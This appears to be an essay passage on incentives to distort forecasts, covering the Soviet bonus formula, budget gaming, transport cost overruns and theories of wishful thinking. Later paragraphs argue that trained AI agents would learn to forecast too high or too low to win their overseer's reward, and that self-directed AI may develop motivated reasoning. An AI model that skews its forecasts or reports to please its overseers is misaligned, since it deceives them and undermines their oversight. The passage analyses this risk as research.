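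Under a reform that began in 1971, the planners still proposed a target T and a bonus B, but the enterprise could then choose its own target F. If it went on to produce y, its bonus was

B + β(F − T) + α(y − F) if y was at least F

B + β(F − T) − γ(F − y) if y was less than F

The coefficients had to satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. With T at 100, B at 1,000, and coefficients of 7, 10 and 13, a manager who can produce 120 units gets 1,200 for promising 120, and 1,140 for promising either 100 or 140. The formula is equivalent to adding 10 to B for each unit produced above 100 and subtracting 3 for each unit by which the promise was wrong. The promise affects only the amount subtracted, so an honest promise earns the most. Zhang and colleagues' reward for a language model's stated confidence has the same structure.

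If the manager isn't sure how much the enterprise will produce, the best promise is one it will meet with probability

(γ − β)/(γ − α)

In the example this is one half, so the manager should promise the median. Raising γ to 19 makes it three-quarters, so the promise should be more cautious.

Enterprises still had a reason to hold back under the scheme, because planners tended to base later targets on past output, and an enterprise that did very well could expect a harder target later. Weitzman thought the reform reduced this problem by lengthening the delay before the harder target, but left the problem out of the formal analysis. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to study it with a two-period model. Weitzman also reported signs that some enterprises had trouble understanding the system. According to lecture slides from AUEB, a university in Athens, letting enterprises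 propose their own targets did not work in practice.

Bonuses tied to budgets also give managers a reason to distort their forecasts. *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) describes a typical plan in which a manager's bonus starts at 80% of budgeted performance and stops growing at 120%. At one large drinks company, a regional head of sales forecast far too little demand so that the forecast would be easy to beat. The operations staff believed the figure, and the region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season.

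Jensen recommends that managers' pay rise linearly with their results, regardless of the budget. Managers then gain nothing by forecasting low, but they also gain nothing by forecasting carefully, whereas the Soviet formula rewarded an accurate promise more than any other. Weitzman thought this mattered because planners need to know in advance how much each enterprise will supply. Jensen's evidence consists mostly of individual cases, and he acknowledges that no good estimates of the total cost exist. Several laboratory experiments have also found that people care about honesty when they propose budgets, even when lying would earn them more.

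When a forecast helps to win approval, forecasters have the opposite incentive. Bent Flyvbjerg and co-authors collected data on 258 transport projects in 20 countries and found that costs usually exceeded forecasts, by about 45% on average for rail. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) argue that forecasts of both costs and benefits are biased as well as inaccurate. In about 20% of cases, however, higher benefits than forecast more than made up for the cost overrun, according to ENR's *Study*, a trade-press article about their work. Benefits from Denmark's Great Belt bridge were 90% above forecast, about twice its percentage cost overrun.

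Flyvbjerg attributes the overruns mainly to optimism and to deliberate misrepresentation by people who want their projects built. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui dispute this in TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*. They call the sample unrepresentative and say that no evidence supports delusion and deception as the main causes. They also object that the starting point for measuring overruns is ambiguous. If a project's estimate is 100 at approval and 130 when the builder signs the contract, and it ends up costing 143, the overrun is 43% measured from approval but 10% measured from the contract.

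Overruns could also happen without any dishonesty. A government that funds the projects with the best forecasts tends to pick ones whose forecasts were too optimistic, an effect called the optimizer's curse, so we can't tell from overruns alone whether forecasters lied.

Reference class forecasting works against both. It starts from the actual costs and benefits of similar projects, and so resembles Smith and Winkler's correction. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) lists it among Flyvbjerg and Bester's proposals, along with rewards for forecasters who turn out to be right.

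The direction of the bias can reverse within a single project. A firm competing for a contract has reason to give a low cost estimate. Weitzman points out that once the firm has a contract under which it bears part of any overrun and keeps a smaller part of any saving, it has reason to give a high estimate. The firm may know the same facts about the project in both cases.

This is judge influence, and it should carry over to any agent that learns which forecasts its overseer rewards. An agent that needs approval for its plans would learn to forecast too high, while an agent scored on how far it beats its own forecast would learn to forecast too low. The critic in a Dreamer-style agent supplies a forecast that serves as this kind of baseline, which is one reason to train it only to match returns and never to make the policy look good. The human evidence is a weaker guide to the size of the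 effect, because people may resist lying for reasons that a trained network does not share.

### Beliefs worth some error

A desire can bias a forecast even if nobody else reads it. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, model people who enjoy looking forward to good things. An optimistic belief makes them happier now but leads to worse decisions later. In the model, people hold the beliefs that maximise their average well-being over time.

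Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of a promotion. Ten percentage points of extra optimism give her 1 unit of pleasure while she waits, and twenty points give her 2. Optimism also leads her to overspend, and the resulting loss grows with the square of the error, so it is 0.5 units at ten points and 2 units at twenty. The best belief for her is 60%. If overspending were ten times as harmful, the best belief would be 51%.

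A small amount of optimism is almost always beneficial in this model, for the same reason that a forecaster who can influence an outcome gains from a small misreport. Brunnermeier and Parker show that people in the model overestimate the return on their investments, prefer assets that resemble lottery tickets, and save too little. Their beliefs are limited, so someone may overestimate the chance that her lottery ticket will win but can't believe she will win without a ticket.

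In the terms used for trained agents, this is direct training on an objective that rewards pleasant forecasts and penalises the harm they cause. The model doesn't specify how a brain would do this, so it is better evidence about what such an objective would produce than about how people think.

Experiments support the model only in part. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which 1,714 people tried to identify patterns, some of which warned of a possible electric shock or loss of money. People were worse at recognizing these warning patterns, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. Higher pay for accuracy reduced the bias only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. The bias disappeared when the patterns signaled monetary gains, although the model would predict optimism about those too.

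### Attention, reinforcement or evidence?

In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with a view to AI safety, argues that the brain has a world model that learns by predicting sensory input and correcting its errors. This limits wishful thinking. People would like their wallets to be full of cash, but they don't keep opening them expecting to find it, because each look corrects the belief.

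Desires can still affect beliefs by influencing what a person reads, looks at and thinks about. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can't just decide to believe it, but they can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories, and let their world model learn from them.

The same process can happen without any outside information. The thought of success keeps people searching for a way to open a coconut, but the thought of failure makes them want to stop looking for reasons their own design might fail. Byrnes suggests this is why companies often give the job of finding flaws to a separate team that wants to find them. Anxious people do dwell on disasters, but he attributes this to involuntary attention, which also makes an itch hard to ignore.

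This is data selection, as in closed-loop identification, but the remaining errors are optimistic because people avoid the information that would correct them. Byrnes expects less of this where mistakes have quick consequences. Few people fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong, while mistaken political beliefs rarely harm the believer directly.

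In the Astral Codex Ten post *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Alexander suggests that reward may shape reasoning as well as behavior. He notes that seeing a lion is very unpleasant. If unpleasant results weakened whatever brain activity came before them, the visual system would learn not to recognize lions. He therefore supposes that the brain reinforces behavior but mostly not perception.

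Some tasks mix the two. Someone who fears being behind on their taxes has to decide both whether to open the budgeting program, which is a behavior, and how seriously to take what it shows. Alexander speculates that the brain may handle such unfamiliar tasks partly in regions that reward can train. If reward had full control, people could convince themselves that their taxes were done, and even 5% of the control could be enough to train them not to check. Not checking is data selection again, but learning to discount bad news would be a weak form of direct training, similar to how training a policy can alter a predictor that shares its weights.

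A third account, which Melnikoff and Strohminger proposed in 2024, treats wishful thinking as a response to evidence. In this account, people with a goal get extra information from feelings that are better or worse than they expected. A person who hopes a stranger is honest may feel better than expected after meeting him and count that in his favor. Someone who hopes to expose him as dishonest could take a similar feeling as a sign of guilt. Both could be following Bayes' rule correctly, even if they started with the same beliefs and saw the same things. Their conclusions would be accurate only if the feelings carried information about the stranger.

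Melnikoff and Strohminger reported that five experiments supported their theory. In *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, Borghi and Shankar (2025) checked the original calculations but did not run a new test of the theory. They reproduced the results of the first two experiments in full, after rewriting part of the analysis code, and those of the third and fifth in part. They could not find the data for the fourth. The findings from the first three held up when they added back participants who had failed attention checks.

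The accounts make different predictions, which experiments could test.

| Account | How a desire changes a belief | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Brunnermeier and Parker | A pleasant belief is worth some error | The bias shrinks as mistakes become more costly |
| Byrnes | Attention selects the evidence | The bias shrinks when everyone attends to the same evidence |
| Alexander | Reward partly trains the belief | The bias grows with repeated reward, even with the same evidence and attention |
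| Melnikoff and Strohminger | Feelings count as evidence | The bias follows unexpected feelings and fades when people learn that the feelings have another cause |

Engelmann and Lebreton's participants couldn't choose which patterns to look at, so selective searching can't fully explain their errors. But they could have paid more attention to some parts of a pattern than to others, so the result doesn't rule out Byrnes's account. More than one account may be right. Byrnes also describes a second way feelings can affect beliefs, by helping to define concepts. For instance, a person who dislikes a group is more likely to classify it as a cult, even when everyone has seen the same facts.

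Byrnes expects future AI to have some motivated reasoning too, because an AI that can direct its own thinking and choose what to learn from will have the same loophole as people. He doubts that an AI without this freedom, such as GPT-4, could do innovative science at a human level. Language-model agents that decide what to search for and which experiments to run already have some of this freedom, but their choices permanently affect their world models only if developers train on the results.

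He also thinks the problem may not matter much, because a sufficiently capable AI would see the value of accurate beliefs and learn habits that correct for its biases. His umbrella example suggests that such habits develop easily when errors quickly have bad consequences, so an agent rewarded before anyone checks its forecasts would have less reason to learn them.
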